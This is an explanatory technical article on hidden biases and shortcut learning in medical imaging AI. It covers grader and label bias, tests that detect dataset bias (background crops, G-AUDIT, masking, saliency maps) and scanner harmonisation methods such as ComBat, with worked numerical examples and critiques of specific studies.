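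The choice of measure could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a new knee. Under a simulated rule that required both severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when the grade was used to measure damage, and 22% when the network's score was used.

### Pain reports have biases too

Two people with the same knee damage may answer a pain questionnaire differently because of their mood, work and expectations. If Black patients on average report the same damage as more painful, the network could have learned this difference in reporting rather than a feature of the knee.

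Networks can recognise race from other kinds of X-ray, and in this collection they can also recognise the clinic. A network that recognised Black patients and raised their scores would shrink the unexplained gap without finding any damage. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, is therefore too quick to present the study as a definitive answer because the network's only input was the X-ray.

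Pierson and colleagues found that the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among other patients, so it was not merely a substitute for race. When they trained the network on four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade, so recognising familiar clinics cannot explain most of the result.

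The most informative check was a network trained without any Black patients. It could not have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, yet it still accounted for roughly 21% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. This is good evidence that the grade misses some painful damage. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to more diverse training data. They may be right, but a network that used race as a shortcut would produce the same difference.

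More than half of the racial gap in pain remained. The remainder may come from causes outside the knee, damage that X-rays do not show, or differences in reporting. Only the patient knows how much a knee hurts, so patients' reports are useful for studying pain, but that doesn't make them a reference standard for joint damage.

*Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found the highest AUCs for networks that predicted surgery, but whether a patient has surgery depends partly on access to care. Black patients in Pierson's data were less likely to have had surgery. The review also found that 97% of the studies trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% had an external test, so most of this research relies on the same patients, clinics and graders.

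### Graders who know the diagnosis or see a suggestion

Information that graders receive before labeling an image can lead them to make the same errors, which neither kappa nor the Dawid and Skene model can detect. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (2025), readers graded X-rays of the joints between the spine and pelvis, first without and then with clinical information. Kappa rose from 0.534 to 0.774 for the right joint and from 0.609 to 0.855 for the left. The information may have helped the readers interpret the images, but they also now knew that the patients had an inflammatory disease that affects these joints, and expecting damage could have made them agree on damage that was not there. Some teams therefore hide the patient's history and any model's output from graders, as in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI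 Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*.

A model's suggestion can greatly affect how accurately radiologists read images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

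The effect was smaller when the mistakes came from a real model. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimates improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert changed a correct estimate to follow the AI's wrong one.

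Researchers often measure this influence as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. That can be sensible if the advice is good and independent. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the expert's final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, which is a concern for labelling projects that pay by the image. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

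Annotators' attitudes to AI also matter, at least outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated labels, and those who liked AI less were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards a language model's suggestions, but leaves open whether experts would be less influenced.

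*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examined what happens when an AI's suggestions and the reference standard come from the same labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students decided whether 50 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative showed osteoarthritis, once without help and once with help from a network trained on that collection's grades. The researchers chose the images so that the network was right on 35 of them. With help, the students first gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change theirs.

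The students' accuracy, measured against the collection's grades, rose significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the 50 images and gave 23 of them grade 1 (doubtful), although the collection had graded none of them 1. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant effect.

Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 doubtful images. After seeing the network's answer, students changed 116 answers on those images to match the collection's label and 26 to contradict it. They had learned the collection's cutoff from the network's suggestions, in cases where the new panel would not give a definite answer. If the students had been labelling a training set, the next network would have learned the same cutoff, and their labels would have seemed to confirm it independently.

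The new panel is not clearly the better standard. Before discussion, its members agreed with a kappa of only 0.181 across the five grades. They also gave higher grades on average than the collection's readers, which may be just another difference in threshold.

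## Tests that look for bias in a dataset

Krause and colleagues learned only from their specialists' discussions of disagreements that the specialists used different rules for macular oedema. Such discussions would not reveal that one class of images has slightly more sensor noise than the other. Researchers have developed several tests for such hidden differences, some for use on a dataset before a diagnostic network is trained on it and others for use on the trained network.

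### Training on the background

Lior Shamir, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, has used one of the simplest tests since 2008, when he applied it to collections of faces. It has three steps:

1. Cut a small square, usually 20 by 20 pixels, from the same place in every image, where there should be no relevant content.
2. Give each square the label of the image it came from.
3. Train a network on some of the squares and test it on the others.

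If the squares contain no information about the label, the network should do no better than chance. A score above chance means that the classes differ in something else, such as noise, brightness or file compression. The test can reveal such a difference even if nobody suspected a particular cause. The experiments on COVID-19 X-rays with blacked-out lungs tested the same idea.

The poster *Systematic biases in machine learning and their impact on astronomy research* (Shamir, 2023) reports a test on chest X-rays with four possible labels, one of them COVID-19. A network classified 67% of the images correctly when given the whole image, and 62% when given only a corner that contained no part of the body. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a similar result for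 Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images with eight classes. Accuracy on blank corners was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

An above-chance score shows that the background can predict the label, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. A score at chance is evidence against bias only in the part of the image that the researchers cropped for the test, so squares cropped from the corner would miss a ruler in the middle.

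### Thirteen cancer datasets and the wrong baseline

In March 2026, Okonoda and colleagues, including Shamir, applied the test to thirteen widely used cancer datasets covering skin lesions, breast ultrasound, lung CT and stained tissue. They reduced every dataset to two classes, cancer and no cancer, and took squares from the four corners and the centre of each image. They then trained four standard networks on the whole images and on each set of squares. They report accuracies of up to 93% on the squares and conclude that bias affects every type of cancer and image they studied.

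They compared these accuracies with 50%, which is the right baseline only if both classes are equally common. A network that assigns every image to the larger class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the images. The table compares the two figures for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Network and squares | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | VGG16, four corners | 73.08% | 73.08% |
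| ISIC-2016 (skin) | VGG16, all five | 80.21% | 80.21% |
| ISIC-2017 (skin) | VGG16, all five | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | InceptionV3, three corners | 81.36% | 81.36% |

In BreastMNIST, 570 of the 780 images (73.08%) are normal or benign, and the official test set has the same proportion (114 of 156). In the official test sets of the two skin collections, 304 of 379 lesions (80.21%) are benign and 483 of 600 (80.50%) are not melanoma. All three test-set percentages match the reported accuracies.

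The paper's own results for PathMNIST are enough to show that InceptionV3 classified every image as cancer. Its recall (sensitivity) was 100%, so it flagged every cancer image. Its accuracy and precision were both 81.3649%, but accuracy would have been higher than precision if the model had cleared even one image without cancer. (The table's headings are in the wrong order, but the F1 scores make clear which column is which.) These figures also imply that about 81% of the images were labelled as cancer, which is odd because the paper describes only two of the nine tissue types as cancer. The researchers may have grouped the types differently in the experiment.

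The 93% figure comes from DermaMNIST, another skin collection, where all four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners. Sixteen separately trained networks are very unlikely to make the same number of mistakes unless they all give the same answer for every image. The paper's most striking number is therefore evidence of class imbalance, not of a hidden signal in the background.

### What remains after balancing

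Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with the same number of images in each class, which should have solved the problem. But they probably balanced only the training images. The PathMNIST results above come from one of these experiments, and if half the test images had shown cancer, a constant answer would have scored 50%, not 81%.

Most of the other balanced results are no stronger:

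- On PathMNIST, the best network trained on squares reached 82.9%. Its precision and recall imply that it recognised only about 9% of the images without cancer.
- On ISIC-2018, accuracy was about 63%, but no network detected more than 8.2% of the cancers. The results for whole images imply that about 62% of the test images were benign, so the squares added almost nothing.
- The table for BreastMNIST contains the ISIC-2018 numbers in a different order, so it gives no result for ultrasound.
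- On ISIC-2019, the squares did about as well as chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

Two results might still be evidence of bias. For DermaMNIST, with 458 images per class, accuracy on the corner squares was often above 90%. If the test set was balanced too, this would be strong evidence of bias, because the corners show only skin. But giving every image the same label would also exceed 90% on the original test set, so the result means little without the class counts. For BreakHis, a set of breast tissue images, most networks reached 70% to 80% accuracy with 405 images per class. Without balancing, about 69% of its images at the lowest magnification show cancer. On those images, VGG16 reached 72% by labeling nearly all of them cancer, and two other networks did worse than they would have by labeling every image cancer.

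One result that is clearly above its baseline comes from a set of 277,524 small images of breast tissue. All four networks classified the squares with about 85% accuracy or more, while always answering "no cancer" would give 72%. But the original images are only 50 by 50 pixels, so each square covers about a sixth of the image and still contains tissue. Tumour may differ from normal tissue in colour or in how crowded its nuclei are, so the accuracy may not be due to bias. The same objection applies to BreakHis and to the centre squares of the lung CT images, which can include part of the nodule.

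The study therefore does not support its general conclusion. The datasets may still be biased, and Bissoto and colleagues found better evidence of bias in ISIC when they covered the lesions. Their evidence is better partly because they reported the AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that gives every image the same answer, however unequal the classes are.

### Images without a blank corner

Tissue slides often have no background to cut out. For such images, Erukude and colleagues propose changing the whole image in a way that should harm its visible content more than any hidden signal. They used a median filter, which smooths out fine noise by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse structure and fine detail while keeping track of where each lies. They trained networks on the changed images and compared accuracy with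 that on the originals.

| Dataset | Original | Wavelet | Median | Median, then wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs from many sources) | 59% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images (photographs from several sources) | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Lung CT scans | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |

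Accuracy fell for the photographs but stayed about the same or rose for the three sets made under controlled conditions, which earlier tests had found to be biased. Erukude and colleagues therefore treat stable accuracy as a warning sign of bias. A Fourier transform, which turns the image into a map of its frequencies, lowered accuracy for every set, so it did not help identify the biased ones.

The evidence for medical images is thin, because only one of the datasets was medical. Accuracy can also remain stable for reasons other than bias. A large white area in a lung is still visible after smoothing, and a network that recognises objects perfectly may still do so after some detail is lost. The test can also miss bias. If the shortcut is fine sensor noise, a median filter may remove it, and the fall in accuracy would look like evidence against bias.

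*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024), a master's thesis, describes a related test that cuts each image into tiles and shuffles them. This destroys the shape of an object but preserves noise and colour. It also preserves the texture of a tumour, so it would not separate disease from staining on a tissue slide.

### Measuring what an attribute reveals

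None of these tests can identify the cause of a difference. G-AUDIT, which Drenkow and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration, starts with the possible causes. For each attribute recorded with the images, it measures utility (how much the attribute reveals about the label) and detectability (how well a network can read the attribute from the image). ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July that the study had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

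Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a disease with prevalence p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is highest, at 1 bit, when half the patients have the disease. The second term is the uncertainty that remains on average once the attribute is known.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 skin lesions, 100 are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 40 of the malignant lesions and 90 of the benign ones.

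1. Before anyone checks for a ruler, p is 0.10 and the entropy is 0.469 bits.
2. Among the 130 images with a ruler, p is 0.31 and the entropy is 0.890. Among the 870 without one, p is 0.07 and the entropy is 0.362.
3. The weighted average is 0.13 × 0.890 + 0.87 × 0.362 = 0.431.
4. The mutual information is 0.469 − 0.431 = 0.038 bits.

The ruler removes only 8% of the uncertainty about malignancy but multiplies the odds by four, so a utility that looks negligible can still matter. Drenkow and colleagues rescale their values to allow for entropy and chance agreement, so they are not in bits.

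To measure detectability, the test divides the images into several parts and trains a network to predict the attribute from all parts but one. The network then predicts the attribute for the part left out. This is repeated until every image has a prediction, and the test then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

### When to hold the label constant

An attribute can seem detectable even when it is not visible in the images. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this with an "invisible artefact", an invented attribute that was assigned more often to malignant skin lesions without changing the images. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance because they could recognise malignancy and infer the attribute from it.

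Measuring detectability separately within each class solves this problem. If every lesion in a group is malignant, recognising malignancy no longer helps a network predict whether the artefact is present. When Pavlak and colleagues conditioned on the label, the apparent detectability of the artefact disappeared, but real artefacts remained detectable. A network recognised faint added noise perfectly, and its score after conditioning was still 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With noise five times fainter, the AUC fell to 0.71 and the score to 0.05.

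Conditioning on the label is right when the disease determines what the image looks like, as when the label comes from a biopsy, but it can be wrong when a person assigns the label after looking at the image. Suppose a radiologist writes "pneumonia" if an X-ray shows a shadow or if the patient comes from intensive care, and shadows are equally common inside and outside intensive care. Among X-rays labelled pneumonia, every one without a shadow must then come from intensive care. A network could predict the ward from the absence of a shadow, even though the ward leaves no visible trace in the image. This is the same selection effect as in Berkson's bias, and Drenkow and colleagues therefore do not condition in such cases.

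### Image height and year in a skin dataset

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, leaving out those with missing information, to examine malignancy.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
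| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes of most concern describe the file rather than the patient, and probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could detect them even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Pavlak and colleagues found something similar in HAM10000, a collection from two sites, where the image's source was a greater concern than skin colour, rulers or ink. ICT Health describes one clinic with many high-risk patients and another with far fewer cancers, each with its own camera.

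Detectability and accuracy are on different scales, so a low detectability doesn't mean that a network can't predict the attribute. Sex had a detectability of only 0.168, yet the network that predicted it had an F1 score of 0.74.

To estimate how much performance a model could lose at a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that a network could detect with certainty. They varied how strongly the mark correlated with the diagnosis in training, then reversed the correlation in the test, so that every benign lesion had the mark and no malignant one did. When the mark's utility matched that measured for year, height and width, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

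This is a worst case for one attribute and doesn't measure what happens to networks trained on ISIC 2019. The real attributes are somewhat harder to detect than the mark, and few clinics would have images in which the association is completely reversed.

G-AUDIT also cannot decide whether a model should use an attribute such as age, which dermatologists take into account.

A more serious limit is that the method can test only recorded attributes. If a sensor fails halfway through a study and nobody has kept the scan dates, G-AUDIT has no relevant attribute to test. It also examines attributes one at a time, so it could miss the many weak associations that Bissoto and colleagues thought a network trained on skin images might combine. Shamir's background test can detect an unrecorded difference but cannot identify it, so the two methods are useful together.

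### Hiding the relevant part of the image

Researchers can test a trained network by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would use. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and two versions that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. They then tested each network on all five.

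Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle hidden still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five findings, including pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and X-ray view scored between 0.60 and 0.77. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

Training a network on images with the lungs masked shows what information is available outside the lungs. When a network trained on unmasked images is tested on masked ones, the result shows what that network can use, but its performance may fall partly because its training images did not contain the black shapes.

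Some findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, are visible outside the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to examine masked images. The resident identified two of the 35 findings in images without the lungs. This suggests that the networks relied mostly on features that doctors do not use, although those features may still be related to the disease.

Masking misses a shortcut that lies inside the relevant region. The same researchers tested networks on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 retinal photographs from three cameras, including some of eyes with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. The results showed no obvious sign of a shortcut, with an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 with the whole image, 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 with a rectangle over the disc.

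But the networks responded to the size of the optic disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in one class but not the other, the AUC of the network trained only on cut-out discs rose to 1.0. This does not establish that a network trained on whole photographs uses disc size, because the training images were cut-outs and the larger area also showed a little more of the retina. It does show that a network can use the relevant part of an image without relying on signs of disease there.

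### Heat maps and their blind spots

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image influence a network's output. SHAP, the method that Sourget and colleagues used, divides an image into small regions, covers different combinations of them and calculates how much each region contributed to the output. On X-rays, it highlighted pacemakers as contributing to the prediction of an enlarged heart. Such a finding is easy to understand, and researchers can test it directly by removing the pacemaker from the image.

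Other maps highlighted the edges of the X-ray for no visible reason. For glaucoma, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which would reassure a doctor even if the network were measuring only the disc's size. Sourget and colleagues also point out that the method may miss noise that a scanner spreads over the entire image. No single region stands out, so the map could look normal even if the network relies on the scanner's noise pattern.

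Averaging many maps can hide a shortcut that affects only some patients, such as a marker that appears in one X-ray in twenty. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore sort images by the pattern of their maps before averaging. They compare the network under test with one that recognises a suspected attribute and another that learned the diagnosis from data balanced for that attribute. In collections that included CheXpert, ISIC 2019 and a set of lymph node slides, they found several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. A reviewer can use these patterns to choose a smaller group of images to inspect first. Like G-AUDIT, though, the method requires labels for the attribute.

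### Reading a network's internal features

A probe, such as the small classifier that predicted race from the features of frozen networks, can detect information that is spread across the whole image and would not appear on a heat map. But that probe succeeded even on networks with random weights, so its success does not show whether a network uses the information.

Measuring the similarity between these features can also mislead. In the retinal photographs, the features of a whole image had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 to those of the same image without the disc, and 0.69 to those of the image with only the disc visible. This difference does not show that the network relied on the surroundings, because the AUC without the disc was close to chance. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the similarity was higher without the disc because removing it changes far fewer pixels than removing everything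 else.

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and tested 12 of them on artificial features. Three of the 12 reported a shortcut every time, even in features with no planted shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms. On real features from CheXpert, between six and eight of 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five of ten.

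Agreement between methods is useful only if they can fail independently. All of these methods used the same features, and several essentially tested whether those features differ between groups. Such a difference, for example between men and women, can reflect real anatomy that has no effect on the diagnosis.

### What a new hospital cannot reveal

An external test measures whether the network works on other patients, which is what matters most to a hospital. But a low score alone is not enough to identify the cause, because patients, machines and labels usually all change at once.

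Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 images from NIH. Those trained on whole images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72, well below their internal scores. If shortcuts outside the lungs had caused the whole drop, networks trained on the lungs alone should have done better. They did better only for collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.56, and for an enlarged heart they scored 0.58 instead of 0.72. The comparison was not quite fair because the NIH images were unmasked and these networks had been trained only on the lungs. The heart also lies partly outside the lung outline, so masking the training images removed evidence of an enlarged heart along with any shortcut.

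A good score on images from another hospital can also be misleading if both hospitals' images have the same bias. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs could score well at many new hospitals.

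## Collecting and training to reduce the bias

An audit of a finished dataset can reveal that scanner and diagnosis are correlated, but by then it may be impossible to separate their effects. A team that is still planning its scans can often prevent the correlation with a better schedule.

| Rule | Bias it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan patients and controls on the same devices in the same weeks | Instrument bias | Slower recruitment, and no healthy images from an old archive |
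| Recruit both classes from the same stream of patients, such as everyone referred with a suspected disease | Sampling bias | At a prevalence of 2%, 100 cases require about 5,000 patients |
| Photograph a lesion before anyone marks it, and put a ruler in every picture or in none | Observer bias in the image | A little time per patient |
| Give every grader images from every site, with some images in common | Observer bias in the label | Extra readings, and data transfers between hospitals |
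| Hide the patient's history and any model's output from graders | Observer bias in the label | Worse labels where the diagnosis depends on the history |
| Record the device, settings, software version, date, view and grader | None directly, but audits and corrections need this information | Staff time, and a greater risk of identifying patients |

In a small study, tossing a coin for each person can still leave device and diagnosis correlated. Randomising in pairs is safer. The clinic randomly assigns one of every two successive patients to each device, and does the same with the volunteers. With 15 patients and 15 volunteers, the worst split is 8 to 7 in one group and 7 to 8 in the other, which gives a φ of (8 × 8 − 7 × 7) / (15 × 15) = 0.07.

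Using a single device would remove the link between device and class more easily, but the network would then learn from only one machine. The COVID-19 network from Santander, trained on images from one Fujifilm model, did no better than chance on images from a General Electric machine. A network meant for many hospitals is better trained on images from several devices, with both classes scanned on each.

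Scheduling cannot remove every link between disease and the way an image is taken, because patients who are too ill to stand need a bedside X-ray. The team can include bedside X-rays of patients with other illnesses, or set a separate threshold for each view.

Graders need to read some of the same images so that Dawid and Skene's model can distinguish a lenient grader from a clinic with sicker patients. Having a second person grade one image in ten adds only 10% to the number of readings.

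Hiding the patient's history from readers works well for findings they can identify from the image alone, such as microaneurysms. It works less well for pneumonia, because a shadow on the lung means something different in a patient with a fever. Readers can label each image first without the history and then with it, and the team can keep both labels.

Teams should also check the information recorded in scanner headers, which is often incomplete. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that one header field gave the X-ray view for only 56.5% of 22,274 images. In 2.9% of those, it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

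### Scanner effects that survive preprocessing

Most researchers have to work with existing scans. In brain MRI, they usually try to correct for differences between scanners afterwards, which is called harmonisation. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of the difference remains after standard preprocessing.

Researchers took 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched them by age and sex. Both studies had used Siemens scanners with very similar settings. The researchers removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains and equalised the intensities. A random forest, a simpler classifier than a neural network, still identified which study a scan came from with 97% accuracy. Even grey matter maps calculated from the scans revealed the study with 80% to 97%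 accuracy, depending on the software and alignment.

Classifiers were trained to recognise sex. "Rigid" alignment only moves and rotates the brain, while "affine" alignment also stretches it to a standard size, which removes a real difference in brain size between men and women.

| Training and test data | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, sexes balanced | 82.6% | 79.7% |
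| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

Affine alignment lowered accuracy in three of the four tests but raised it in the one where the study a scan came from indicated the person's sex. A preprocessing step meant to make scans comparable can therefore remove real information and make the shortcut more useful.

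Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found the same kind of signal in 546 brain scans from six American sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier identified the site with a score of 0.95 from images shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. The features of a pretrained network gave the same score, and those of an untrained one gave 0.96. Cleaner pretraining data would not have removed the signal, because it was already in the scans. Some of it may come from differences between the people each site recruited, although adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the result.

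### How ComBat corrects measurements

The most popular harmonisation method is ComBat, which researchers first developed for genetic data. It usually corrects measurements taken from the scans, such as the thickness of the cortex in one region. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, explain its model, which for one person and one region is

measurement = α + βx + γ + δε

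where α is the overall average and x contains known facts about the person, such as age and sex, whose effects are β. The additive site effect γ shifts every measurement from a site up or down. The multiplicative site effect δ widens or narrows the spread of ε, the person's remaining deviation from the average. ComBat estimates all of these from the data and then calculates

corrected measurement = (measurement − α − βx − γ) / δ + α + βx

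Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable if a site scanned few people. ComBat therefore shrinks each estimate towards the site's average over all regions, and shrinks it more if the site scanned fewer people.

The model assumes that age and sex have the same effect β at every site. If one scanner also exaggerates the change with age, the groups remain misaligned after correction. Jodoin and colleagues got reasonable results with 16 to 32 people from the site, as long as their ages spanned at least 40 years.

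### When site and disease coincide

ComBat treats any difference between sites that x does not explain as a scanner effect. Suppose that sites A and B have identical scanners and each scan 100 people. Site A scans 90 patients and 10 healthy people, and site B scans 10 patients and 90 healthy people. The cortex is 2.3 mm thick in patients and 2.5 mm in healthy people.

1. The average is 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.32 mm at site A and 2.48 mm at site B.
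2. If x does not include the diagnosis, ComBat attributes the difference of 0.16 mm to the scanners. It adds 0.08 mm to every measurement at A and subtracts 0.08 mm at B (ignoring the adjustment for small samples and for spread).
3. Patients now average 0.9 × 2.38 + 0.1 × 2.22 = 2.364 mm, and healthy people 0.1 × 2.58 + 0.9 × 2.42 = 2.436 mm.

The difference between patients and healthy people has fallen from 0.2 mm to 0.072 mm, although the scanners never differed. With equal groups, the share of the disease effect that remains is 1 − φ², which is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 here and would be 0 if φ were 1.

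Adding the diagnosis to x preserves the disease effect, as long as at least one of the two sites has both patients and healthy people. If all the patients come from one site and all the healthy people from the other, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) goes further and calls harmonisation fundamentally ill-posed whenever site and biology are confounded.

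Protecting the diagnosis creates a second problem for machine learning. To correct a new patient's scan, ComBat needs x, which now includes the diagnosis the network is supposed to predict. By the formula above, changing the diagnosis changes the corrected measurement by β(1 − 1/δ), so unless δ is 1, correcting test scans using their true diagnoses leaks information about those diagnoses to the network.

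Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured both problems on real MRI data. In the "linked" dementia experiment, one site had 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls, and the other had 10 patients and 100 controls. In the linked sex experiment, one sex made up 95% of one study's participants and 5% of the other's. The table gives the AUCs.

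| Task | Site and label | No harmonisation | ComBat, label not protected | ComBat, label protected | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Linked | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dementia | Balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sex | Linked | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sex | Balanced | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When ComBat was not set to preserve the variable being predicted, it removed much of the real signal from data in which that variable was linked to site. When Nieto and colleagues predicted age from four studies that covered different age ranges, this form of ComBat raised the average error from 6.2 to 15.9 years, because the model predicted the average age for almost everyone. In balanced data, harmonisation neither helped nor harmed.

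Nieto and colleagues' own method, PrettYharmonize, avoids using the true label of a test scan. It corrects the scan once for every possible label, makes a prediction from each version, and combines the predictions with a second model. They consider it a viable alternative because it performs as well as the methods that leak test labels. But in the data where site and dementia were linked, the site alone would predict dementia with an AUC of 0.91, and the test data had the same link. The method's score of 0.84 on these data, against 0.71 on balanced data, may therefore come partly from the site. Testing it on data with the link reversed would show whether it does.

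Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown label with several statistical estimates of it in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*. Using simulations and two collections of scans of older people, they report high accuracy without inflated scores in unbalanced data.

A simpler approach is to estimate the site effects from healthy people only and then apply the correction to everyone. In the example above, healthy people average 2.5 mm at both sites, so ComBat would change nothing and preserve the whole disease effect. Jodoin and colleagues tried this at a site with 100 healthy people and 52 patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild impairment. The patients remained distinct when ComBat was fitted to the healthy people alone, but including the patients in the fit pushed their measurements into the normal range.

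This approach requires healthy scans from every site, which hospitals often lack. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) uses a small neural network to filter out likely patients before the fit. It reports smaller errors than with conventional statistical filters across six neurological conditions. If the filter misses people with mild disease, they will still affect the correction.

Scanning the same volunteers, or the same phantom, at every site gives the most reliable estimate of a scanner effect. The review *Image harmonization* calls this prospective harmonisation, because the team must plan it into the study. It is expensive, and Nieto and colleagues point out that the equipment can change afterwards.

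Removing site information from a network's features can also make the network less accurate. Rahbar used a network that outlines brain structures and, at all five of its stages, repeatedly trained a classifier to recognise the site and deleted the feature directions it used. The overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, and to almost zero for the hippocampus. Deleting the same number of random directions barely changed the overlap. Many of the deleted directions evidently encode anatomy as well as site, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since directions that distinguish sites are likely to carry more of the variation in the features than random ones.

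### Training against a known attribute

Other methods leave the images alone and change how the network learns. Reweighting gives each image a weight of

w = P(attribute) × P(label) / P(attribute and label together)

so that the attribute and the label are independent in the weighted data. Take the invented set of 1,000 skin lesions, in which 40 of the 100 malignant lesions and 90 of the 900 benign ones have a ruler.

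| Images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 40 | 0.13 × 0.10 / 0.04 = 0.325 | 13 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 60 | 0.87 × 0.10 / 0.06 = 1.45 | 87 |
| Benign, ruler | 90 | 0.13 × 0.90 / 0.09 = 1.30 | 117 |
| Benign, no ruler | 810 | 0.87 × 0.90 / 0.81 = 0.967 | 783 |

After reweighting, images with rulers account for 13% of the weight in both classes, so a ruler no longer predicts cancer. But if a group is very small, a few images get very large weights and the network may memorise them. If a group has no images, as in many COVID-19 datasets, reweighting cannot work.

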